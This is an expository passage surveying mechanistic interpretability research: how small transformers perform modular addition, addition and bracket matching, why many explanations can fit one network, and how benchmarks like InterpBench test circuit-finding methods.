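Zhong, Liu and colleagues found in *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) that a different computation can produce the same output. They call Nanda and colleagues' algorithm the Clock. It has to multiply a function of $a$ by a function of $b$, which attention can do because it multiplies values by weights that depend on other tokens. Zhong and colleagues trained one-layer transformers to add modulo 59, and in one version they fixed all attention weights at the same value, so the attention layer could only add the two embeddings. This network also learned the task and placed the numbers on circles.

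It used what they call the Pizza algorithm, which starts from the midpoint between the two points on the circle:

$$\tfrac12(E_a + E_b) = \cos\!\big(\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\big)\,\Big(\cos\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2}\Big).$$

All pairs with the same sum have their midpoints on one line through the centre. For 3 and 6 modulo 7, the midpoint at $k = 1$ is (−0.14, −0.17). For 1 and 1, which also add up to 2, it is (0.62, 0.78), on the same line but on the other side of the centre. The network has to ignore the side, which requires an absolute value. The MLP can compute one easily, because its ReLU neurons set negative inputs to zero and $|x| = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$. The resulting score is

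$$\big|\cos\!\big(\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\big)\big|\,\cos(w(a+b-c)).$$

The Clock's score lacks the first factor, which is small when $a$ and $b$ lie nearly opposite each other. For 3 and 6, this factor is 0.22 at $k = 1$, but 0.90 at $k = 2$ and 0.62 at $k = 3$, so the other frequencies make up for the weak one.

In the network with fixed attention, the Pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in the scores from each circle, and the Clock formula explained about 75%. When the researchers kept only one circle of the embedding, accuracy was 32.8% overall and zero for certain values of $a - b$. With three circles, it was 91.4%. A standard transformer reached 100% with three circles, and its accuracy with one circle did not depend on $a - b$. Networks switched abruptly from one algorithm to the other as the researchers varied the network's width or the strength of attention. Some networks ran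 several imperfect Pizzas in parallel, and others used no circles at all.

Deleting frequencies from the output would damage both the Clock and the Pizza algorithm, so that test can't distinguish them. Zhong and colleagues could tell them apart only because they knew that the two formulas depend differently on $a - b$.

### One description for both

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that both algorithms are versions of a more general one, modelled on the Chinese Remainder Theorem. By this theorem, you can identify any number from 0 to 90 from its remainders on division by 7 and by 13, because 91 = 7 × 13. If the remainders are 3 and 10, the number must be 10. Each remainder leaves a set of candidates, and the two sets have only one number in common.

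A prime modulus has no factors to divide by, but a neuron with a single frequency still responds to a set of numbers near its peak. In the table for $p = 7$, the numbers with positive scores are 1, 2 and 3 at $k = 1$; 2, 5 and 6 at $k = 2$; and 0, 2 and 4 at $k = 3$. Only 2 is in all three sets. McCracken and colleagues call such sets approximate cosets and the strategy the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem.

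They proved that the number of frequencies needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus $p$. By their formula, when $p = 113$, six random frequencies are enough for a 90% chance that every wrong answer scores at least 10% below the correct one. The number of frequencies in their trained networks also grew roughly logarithmically. With a modulus of 66, the networks tended to use frequencies that divide 66, which give exact remainders.

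By design, the general algorithm does not specify how a network computes each set. McCracken and colleagues compare it to breadth-first search, which a programmer can write with a linked list or a queue. Clock and Pizza can therefore both fit this description and still differ in the steps Zhong and colleagues examined.

In *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) go further and claim that those steps don't differ either. They looked at the inputs to the MLP neurons of each frequency, which should lie on a circle in a Clock and be midpoints that fill a disc in a Pizza. They found a disc in both kinds of network, including one that Zhong and colleagues had published as a Clock, and concluded that the Clock does not arise naturally. If they are right, attention mostly adds, and the ReLU neurons do the multiplying even in networks where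 attention could do it.

The networks still differ in their final scores. Zhong and colleagues measured how much the correct answer's score varies for reasons other than $a - b$, on a scale from 0 to 1. The result was 0.85 for the standard transformer and 0.17 for the one with fixed attention. Both findings can hold, because a network can start from a disc and have its MLP remove most of the dependence on $a - b$. The circles themselves are hardly in dispute, and *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) cites seven earlier studies that found them.

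### Algorithmic cores

Nanda and colleagues had to suspect that the network used waves before they could test for them. Schiffman's method, which found the shared dynamics in transformers trained on Markov chains, requires no such guess. It looks for directions along which a layer's activations vary and to which the output is sensitive. Let each row of $H$ be the activations for one input, with the mean removed, and each row of $J$ the slope of one output with respect to those activations. The method decomposes their product,

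$$HJ^\top = U\Sigma V^\top,$$

and takes the directions $H^\top U_r$, where $U_r$ holds the first $r$ columns of $U$. These directions span the "algorithmic core". A direction that varies a lot but has no effect on the output contributes nothing to the product. Neither does a direction that never varies, however sensitive the output is to it. The method thus guards against the error Emneby and colleagues exposed, where ordinary regression relied on a direction with almost no variance.

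Schiffman then checks that the network still works when only the core remains and performs at chance when the core is removed. Finally, Schiffman fits a matrix $A$ that describes how the core's coordinates change from one step of the computation to the next.

For modular addition, one step means adding 1. Schiffman trained three two-layer transformers modulo 53. In each, a core formed at about epoch 800, just as the network grokked. The eigenvalues of $A$, which describe how it stretches and turns the coordinates, then moved onto the circle of radius 1, so adding 1 rotates the coordinates without shrinking them. Each pair of eigenvalues $e^{\pm 2\pi i k/53}$ is a rotation at frequency $k$.

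All three networks learned to rotate, but they used different frequencies, and each used more than the one strictly needed. The kind of computation therefore recurs between runs, while the frequencies are largely set by chance during training. The eigenvalues probably can't show whether a network uses the Clock or the Pizza algorithm, because both end with a vector that turns by the same angle when the sum increases by 1.

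The size of a core also depends on when training stops. When Schiffman continued training to 20,000 epochs with weight decay, the cores grew from about 15 dimensions to 50 and approached the maximum of 26 frequencies. The number of dimensions sufficient for the task stayed about the same, but breaking the network required removing many more. Switching weight decay off after grokking kept the cores small.

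Weight decay can favor a solution with more frequencies because it penalizes squared weights. Suppose the correct answer needs a lead of 1. One frequency of strength 1 has a squared size of 1, while 26 frequencies of strength 1/26 give the same lead with a total squared size of $26 \times (1/26)^2 = 1/26$. This doesn't happen in every network, since Nanda and colleagues' one-layer model relied on five frequencies after 40,000 epochs with weight decay. Schiffman's argument assumes that the frequencies occupy nearly perpendicular sets of weights, which may not hold in the smaller network.

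Such redundancy complicates any test that removes parts. In six language models, Schiffman extracted a core for sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary". Flipping the core at the last token made the models choose the other name, but removing it barely reduced performance. Performance fell towards chance only after Schiffman removed the cores at both the last token and the repeated name.

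### An addition model inside a larger one

A network that has learned a well-understood algorithm might be reusable as a ready-made component. In *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits*, Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024) tried this with ordinary addition, with each digit as a separate token.

The model writes its answer from left to right, so, unlike in the reversed-addition task, it has to work out every carry before writing the first digit. In 44444 + 55556 = 100000, a carry from the last column runs through all the others. A one-layer model from this study's predecessor, *Understanding Addition in Transformers* (2023), was about 99% accurate but failed on long chains of carries like this one.

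Quirke and colleagues found that two layers with three heads each were enough for addition, and their model answered a million questions without an error. The model sorts each pair of digits into one of three classes. A pair that sums to 10 or more always carries, a pair that sums to 8 or less never does, and a pair that sums to 9 carries only if it receives a carry from the column to its right. Combining the classes column by column gives every carry. The researchers traced these steps to particular nodes, each of which is one head or MLP layer at one token position.

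They then copied a six-digit addition model into the first two layers and first three heads of an untrained model with three layers and four heads. They trained the combined model on 80% subtraction and 20% addition, and it also learned both tasks, making no errors in a million questions. The table shows how many nodes one such model used for each type of question. Half of its 96 useful nodes came from the addition model.

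| Question | Inserted nodes used (of 48) | Other nodes used (of 48) |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 42 | 19 |
| Subtraction, positive answer | 40 | 30 |
| Subtraction, negative answer | 29 | 24 |

The model clearly reused the inserted nodes for subtraction. But it also used most of the other nodes, and when the answer was negative, it used the two groups at similar rates. Many inserted nodes also changed function. A node that originally added two digits typically came to subtract them as well.

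To keep the inserted part intact, the researchers copied its original weights back every 100 steps. When they restored only the heads, the model made 3 addition errors and 8 subtraction errors per million. When they also restored the MLPs, in a model with fewer heads, it made 17 addition errors and 3,120 subtraction errors per million. The verified adder was thus a starting point that training altered, like the weights in selective transfer.

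Insertion may not be necessary for this sharing. In the paper's revised version, which covers 46 models, Quirke and colleagues report that models trained on both addition and subtraction from random weights share nodes just as widely. The networks of Csordás and colleagues learned addition twice, but with separate inputs and outputs, whereas the two tasks here use the same token positions.

The revised version also has a causal test of whether shared nodes do the same work in addition and subtraction, which counting them doesn't show. In one mixed model, the researchers replaced the activity that determines which operation the last stage carries out. The model then answered subtraction questions with the correct addition digit 96% of the time, so the last stage must serve both operations.

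Redundancy also made the map of useful nodes incomplete here. Quirke and colleagues had built the map by removing nodes one at a time, so it missed several heads that pass on the borrow, because each could be removed without harm while the others remained. When they kept only the mapped nodes, the model got some subtraction digits wrong. Restoring about ten nodes brought subtraction accuracy back to at least 94%, whereas restoring random nodes made little difference until there were about 80 of them.

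### Arithmetic by many small rules

Language models trained on ordinary text seem to do arithmetic less systematically. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how four models, mainly Llama3-8B, perform the four basic operations. They replaced the activity of one component at a time with its activity on a different question. A few attention heads copy the numbers and the operator to the last position, and MLPs in the second half of the network write the answer there. About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough for nearly all of the model's performance.

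Most of these neurons follow simple rules. For 226 − 68, one neuron responds because the result lies between 150 and 180, and others respond because 226 is even. Each neuron slightly raises the scores of the answers that fit its rule, or passes the information to later layers, and 158 gets the highest total. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics". They matched 91% of the important neurons to a type of rule, but they chose the types by looking at neurons and counted any overlap above 60% as a match.

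Removing all neurons of one type lowered accuracy on the questions its rule applies to from about 95% by an average of 29 percentage points. Accuracy on other questions fell by less. Removing neurons for all the rules that apply to a question lowered accuracy far more than removing the same number of neurons for rules that don't apply. The questions the model got wrong had, if anything, more applicable neurons than the ones it got right, but those neurons gave the correct answer slightly less total support.

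These rules are more like the approximate cosets than the labels "algorithm" and "heuristics" imply. Each neuron responds to a set of results, such as those between 150 and 180 or the even ones, and the answer is where the sets overlap. In the modular networks, however, a formula with a few frequencies predicts how nearly all the neurons behave, and together the neurons cover every possible sum. The rules in Llama3-8B have gaps, so a neuron for even results may respond to most of them but not to 226.

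Some studies find more order in language models. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) argues that they use circular representations like those in the small networks. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) describes work by Feucht and colleagues in which a model used the same compact circuit for ordinary sums and for questions like "What month is six months after August?". For the month questions, the model converted the month to a number and added in base 10. But *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) found that Gemma-2-2b did not systematically reuse components for numbers of different lengths, and that its accuracy dropped steeply when one of two six-digit numbers was replaced with a seven-digit number.

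Tokenization may explain part of the contrast with Quirke and colleagues' adders. Llama3-8B encodes 226 as a single token, which makes it hard to carry from digit to digit, and Nikankin and colleagues caution that models with one token per digit might work differently. But Gemma-2 uses one token per digit, so tokenization can't be the whole explanation. Training data may matter as much, because Quirke and colleagues filled 60% of theirs with rare cases, such as long chains of carries, on which a set of approximate rules would fail.

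## Brackets and logic tasks: when one network allows several readings

Hu and colleagues found the heads that a model needs for brackets, but that doesn't reveal what those heads compute. Even when a formula fits a network's outputs, a different one may fit them too, as with the Clock and the Pizza. Nested brackets are a good test of how much we can learn by inspecting a network, because the textbook algorithm is short and suggests exactly what attention should look like.

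### The expected stack

A program can track nested brackets by keeping the unclosed ones on a stack. After `( [ ]`, only `(` remains on the stack, so the only closing bracket that can come next is `)`. A transformer could do much the same by attending, at every position, to the last unclosed bracket. Ebrahimi and colleagues reported attention heads with this pattern in 2020, and Yao and colleagues supported the idea with a mathematical analysis in 2021.

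Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, asked whether transformers usually work this way. Myopic methods examine one part of a network at a time, such as an attention pattern or a weight matrix. The researchers studied two-layer transformers whose first layer outputs only each bracket's type and nesting depth. The second layer must then identify which opening bracket still needs to be closed. Restricting the first layer strengthens their result, because if even these simple transformers can solve the task in many ways, less restricted ones can too.

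### Matched brackets have to cancel

Let $o_{i,d}$ be the first layer's output for an opening bracket of kind $i$ at depth $d$, and $c_{i,d-1}$ its output for the closing bracket that matches it. Wen and colleagues proved that, under mild technical conditions, the transformer can predict perfectly at every length if and only if

$$(o_{i,d} - c_{i,d-1})^\top\, W_K^\top W_Q\, (c_{j,d_1} - c_{l,d_2}) = 0$$

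for all kinds and depths. $W_Q$ and $W_K$ are the matrices that form the queries and keys of the second layer. The product of a key and a query is a score, and attention weights are proportional to the exponentials of the scores. The equation requires the gap in score between an opening bracket and its partner to be the same, whichever closing bracket is attending to them. The ratio of their attention weights is then constant too, so the network can choose their values to cancel every time.

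The table shows what three different heads would compute at the last position of the string `( [ ]` if `(` has the value $v$, `[` has $u$ and `]` has $-u$. It leaves out the marker that starts the string, whose value can be zero.

| Attention pattern | Weight on `(` | Weight on `[` | Weight on `]` | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly stack-like | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 | $0.98\,v$ |
| Uniform | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | $0.33\,v$ |
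| Mostly on the matched pair | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.45 | $0.10\,v$ |

In this architecture, a normalisation step scales each sum to the same length. The MLP therefore receives the same input in all three cases and predicts `)` as the only legal closing bracket. The third head gives 90% of its attention to two brackets that are irrelevant to the answer.

Each `[ ]` pair must cancel because adding more pairs after the `(` doesn't change the right answer. If each pair left even a small remainder, a thousand pairs would outweigh the contribution of `(`, and the network could no longer distinguish this string from one that starts with `{`. Wen and colleagues proved an approximate version of this for training on strings of limited length $N$, in which the remainder from each pair has to shrink in proportion to $1/N$.

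They also proved that a two-layer transformer with uniform attention and no position information can handle nested brackets of any length, as long as the nesting depth is bounded. Matched pairs cancel in the weighted sum of values, leaving one vector for every open bracket. If each bracket type and depth has its own direction, the MLP can pick out the deepest open bracket. The network therefore holds the contents of the stack in this sum, so a map of the attention weights would not show them.

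### One weight matrix at a time

Another of their theorems compares any transformer with $L$ layers to a wider one with $4L$ layers and random weights. With high probability, one can set some of the random weights to zero so that the larger network closely approximates the smaller one. Half of the larger network's layers perform the approximation, while the other half only pass their input on and can be anywhere in the network.

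Any single weight matrix in the large network could belong to an idle layer. The network can therefore be pruned in two ways that leave this matrix unchanged but compute different functions, and nobody could tell the two pruned networks apart by studying that matrix alone.

This theorem is about which networks exist, and ordinary training doesn't work by pruning random weights. The theorem also applies only to passive inspection, because someone who bypassed the idle layer would see no change in the output and know to look elsewhere.

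### What training produces

Wen and colleagues then trained two-layer transformers with a single head on strings of fewer than 28 brackets, using two kinds of bracket and a maximum depth of four. All the models chose the right closing bracket at least 97% of the time, but most of their attention patterns did not look like a stack. The patterns also changed with the random seed. To measure this variation, the researchers summed the squared differences between the attention weights of two models and averaged over 40 initialisations. On the string `[[[[]]]](((())))`, the average difference was 2.20 with position information and 2.27 without it, compared with 2.85 for random patterns.

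The patterns differ, but these numbers don't show that they are unrelated. Random patterns spread their weight over many tokens, which keeps the differences small. Two heads that each put their weight on a single token, but never the same one, would score about 30. When the first layer supplied only kind and depth, in the simplest encoding, the variation fell to 0.24. So in the setting the theorem describes, different seeds gave similar patterns, and much of the variety came from changing the encoding or the learning rate.

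The trained models did much worse on strings of 400 to 500 brackets, about 16 times the training length, so they had not learned a fully general method. Wen and colleagues added a training penalty that applied when a model's prediction changed after matched brackets were added to the front of a string, which should make no difference. Models trained with this penalty came closer to satisfying the balance equation and handled long strings better. How closely a model satisfies the equation depends on its queries, keys and values in combination, and this measure was a useful guide to failures on long strings.

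An attention pattern that looks meaningful can also mislead. In another experiment, Wen and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to output each bracket of a string unchanged, and its head seemed to attend only to closing brackets. But this task can be solved without attention, since the residual stream already carries each token to the output.

As Wen and colleagues point out, none of this rules out analyzing the whole computation. In the `( [ ]` example, multiplying the attention weights by the values would show that the matched pair cancels.

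### Thousands of explanations for one XOR network

Analysing the whole network helps only if the tests can separate right explanations from wrong ones. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) examined whether tests can do this, using networks small enough to list the possible explanations and test them all. Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each. It computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two input bits is 1.

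They first looked for circuits, meaning parts of the network that still compute XOR perfectly on their own, and found 85. For each circuit, they listed every way of labelling its neurons as logic gates that was consistent with the neurons' activations. Each circuit had an average of 536 valid labellings, for a total of 45,543.

They then worked in the opposite direction, starting with two logic formulas for XOR and searching for neurons that respond to interventions exactly as each formula's intermediate steps would. Both formulas matched perfectly, in a total of 159 placements. The researchers counted 56 XOR formulas that a network of this depth could implement, and they tested only these two.

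Such ambiguity can arise even in a single neuron. Suppose its activation is 0 when both inputs are 0, 1 when one of them is 1, and 2 when both are. The neuron is an OR gate if the threshold is between 0 and 1, and an AND gate if it is between 1 and 2. Either label can fit a consistent explanation if other neurons supply the information it leaves out. The neuron is more naturally described as counting the ones, but the search allowed only binary labels, so some of the ambiguity comes from forcing graded activations into two classes.

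Méloux and colleagues also count two explanations as conflicting if they place the same algorithm in different neurons, which adds to the totals. XOR has only four possible inputs, apart from added noise, so an explanation has few chances to fail.

The ambiguity grew with the size of the network, however. As the researchers widened the hidden layers from two to five neurons, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when they started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when they started from formulas. Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four gates, presumably because the network had less spare capacity for each task. In a larger network that tells handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

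Language models also have many circuits for one task, but Bayat Makou found that the different circuits for copying were largely interchangeable. This negative result could mean that the tests were too weak to detect a difference. To check, Bayat Makou trained small transformers to follow two rules, copying from the prompt after one cue and giving a memorised answer after another. In six models that used different components for the two rules, the same tests detected the difference.

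A circuit's apparent accuracy also depends on how researchers run it. Some evaluations keep every outgoing connection of each selected component, even those the search rejected. In Bayat Makou's experiments, this raised apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

### When any algorithm fits

The test that both XOR formulas passed comes from a theory called causal abstraction, which compares a network and an algorithm under interventions. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, state the requirement as

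$$\tau\big(\mathrm{Run}(\mathcal{L}_i)\big) = \mathrm{Run}\big(\mathcal{H}_{\omega(i)}\big).$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_i$ is the network after intervention $i$, and $\mathcal{H}$ is the algorithm. The map $\tau$ translates the network's state into values of the algorithm's variables, and $\omega$ translates each intervention on the network into one on the algorithm. Changing the network and then translating its state must give the same values as making the corresponding change in the algorithm.

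One task is to decide whether two pairs of objects are alike, meaning that both pairs match or neither does. An algorithm can do this by checking whether each pair matches, then comparing the two results. To test whether a network uses this algorithm, researchers run the network on one input and replace the activations that supposedly hold the first pair's result with those from another input. The network's output should match the algorithm's output after the same swap. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps for which the two outputs match.

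In the simplest case, each variable of the algorithm has its own group of neurons. For example, two neurons that compute $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1)$ are both zero exactly when $x_1 = x_2$, so together they encode the result of the first check. Trained networks are rarely organized this way. Geiger and others found no such groups in a network trained on this task, but the algorithm fit the network once they rotated its activation space.

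The rotation could be replaced with a more flexible map. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if any reversible map is allowed, any algorithm for a task fits any network that solves it. The proof's other main assumptions are that different inputs always produce different activations and that every layer can produce every output. The first means that an activation identifies its input, so a flexible enough map can act as a look-up table. The map can itself compute the algorithm's variables from the input, and turn the swapped values back into an activation that gives the desired output.

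In practice, flexible maps fitted even networks that could not do the task. On the same-or-different task, a non-linear map reached over 80% interchange accuracy in a small network with random weights. Sutter and colleagues also tested language models on sentences like Schiffman's about Mary and John, where the model must name the recipient. The algorithm they tested determines the order in which the names recur, then picks the answer. With non-linear maps, it fitted randomly initialised models perfectly, whereas with linear maps, the fit in a 410-million-parameter model improved only as the model learned the task.

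### Restricting the maps and the inputs

Geiger and colleagues accept that whether a network implements an algorithm depends on which translations one allows. They describe a circuit that checks the first pair, then computes the final answer directly from all four objects without checking the second pair. The result of the second check can still be inferred from the first check and the final answer, since the answer is "yes" exactly when the two checks agree. If the translation allows this inference, the circuit implements the three-step algorithm. However, researchers would have to replace whole functions in the circuit to set the second check to a chosen value, which makes it doubtful that the circuit really contains that check.

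Most researchers allow only linear maps, partly because later layers can easily use linearly encoded information. This restriction rules out the look-up table but could miss real structure. For example, Geiger and colleagues mention small recurrent networks that store a sequence of symbols non-linearly. Even linear maps may learn part of the task themselves, since the maps' interchange accuracy sometimes exceeded the model's own accuracy in Sutter and colleagues' experiments.

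Testing on new kinds of input is a useful safeguard for any map. Sutter and colleagues' non-linear maps worked on new sentences, but their accuracy was low when the names in the sentences had not appeared in training. An ordinary test set would not have revealed this, because it resembles the training data. Such tests are easy to create with procedural data, for instance by generating longer strings or deeper nesting.

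Other assumptions are harder to test. *Position* (2026) calls on researchers to state their assumptions openly and lists several behind activation patching, which swaps activations between runs. Two of them are that the chosen components include every causal path and that the swap does not activate a normally dormant parallel circuit.

### Networks with known algorithms

With procedural data, researchers know the rule but not the algorithm the network learned. They can avoid this problem by building networks that implement an algorithm of their choice. *Tracr* (2023) introduced a compiler that turns a short readable program into the weights of a transformer. An interpretability method that fails on such a network is unlikely to be reliable elsewhere, though the paper describes these tests as "a minimum bar rather than a full validation". *TracrBench* (Thurnherr and Scheurer, 2024) provides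 121 programs with their compiled transformers.

Unlike trained networks, compiled networks have mostly zero weights and activations, and no two features share the same directions. A method might do well on them just by finding the parts that aren't zero. For *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) therefore trained transformers to follow known algorithms. During training, they made the same swap in the transformer and in the reference algorithm, and penalised any difference between the outputs.

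This procedure never tests the components that have no assigned role, so they can do part of the computation unnoticed. To prevent this, Gupta and colleagues also swapped the activations of those components and penalised any change in the output. The resulting collection has 86 transformers, 85 based on compiled programs and one on a simplified circuit for sentences like the one about Mary and John. Their weights look much more like those of ordinary trained networks than the compiled versions' weights do. When the researchers removed components, accuracy also changed more like it does in ordinary networks.

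The benchmark can separate methods that earlier comparisons could not. ACDC, which removes connections one by one if they have little effect, beat a method that learns a mask over components ($p \approx 0.0004$). But each transformer performs only one task, and its training forces every step of the algorithm into an assigned component. Ordinary training doesn't do this, so the benchmark may favour methods that assume one step per component. Even when the intended circuit is known, another circuit might pass the same tests.

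In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) used hand-coded algorithms to test a method that compares two networks without identifying the algorithm in either. The task was to decide whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of their algorithms sort the list first, and two look for duplicates by counting. They made 100 variants of each, with different architectures and weights.

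Their measure is based on how often a network's activations are closer to those of a variant of itself than to those of the other network, allowing for linear transformations. It is 1 if the two are equally close on average, and 0 if the network's own variant is always closer. Networks with the same algorithm scored high. Networks with different sorting algorithms averaged 0.43 with each other and 0.01 with networks that used counting algorithms. The method can therefore detect both small and large differences between algorithms, at least when the variants preserve the algorithm. For ordinary language models, the researchers had to make variants by altering components outside a known circuit, so an incomplete circuit could distort the comparison.

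### A score that can favour the worse circuit

Known circuits also let researchers test the scores that guide the search for circuits. The usual score, faithfulness, measures how closely the output matches the original when researchers keep the circuit and replace all other signals. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, made many circuits of equal size by swapping some components of known circuits for others. They compared each circuit's faithfulness with how often it gave the model's own answer on new prompts.

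The standard way to measure a circuit's faithfulness is to replace the signals from outside it with signals from other prompts. In ten transformers from *InterpBench*, this method gave the worse of two altered circuits the higher score in 0.7% to 16.3% of pairs, depending on the task. Replacing the signals with zeros usually made the errors more frequent and more serious. With zeros, the worse circuit on one task scored higher in 72% of comparisons with the known circuit, and in those cases it gave the model's answer 61 percentage points less often on average.

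The problem also affects circuits that automatic methods find in language models. On four tasks, the score ranked the worse circuit higher in 13% to 24% of pairs, depending on the method. The comparison isn't perfect, because Geng and colleagues also replaced signals from outside the circuit when they measured performance on new prompts, so neither measure shows the circuit working in the intact network. Some disagreement is also expected because one score uses probabilities and the other counts matching answers. But restoring some of the original signals corrected the ranking in 96 of 100 selected cases of persistent misranking. The replacement signals therefore caused much of the error in those cases, and a better search for circuits would not have removed it.
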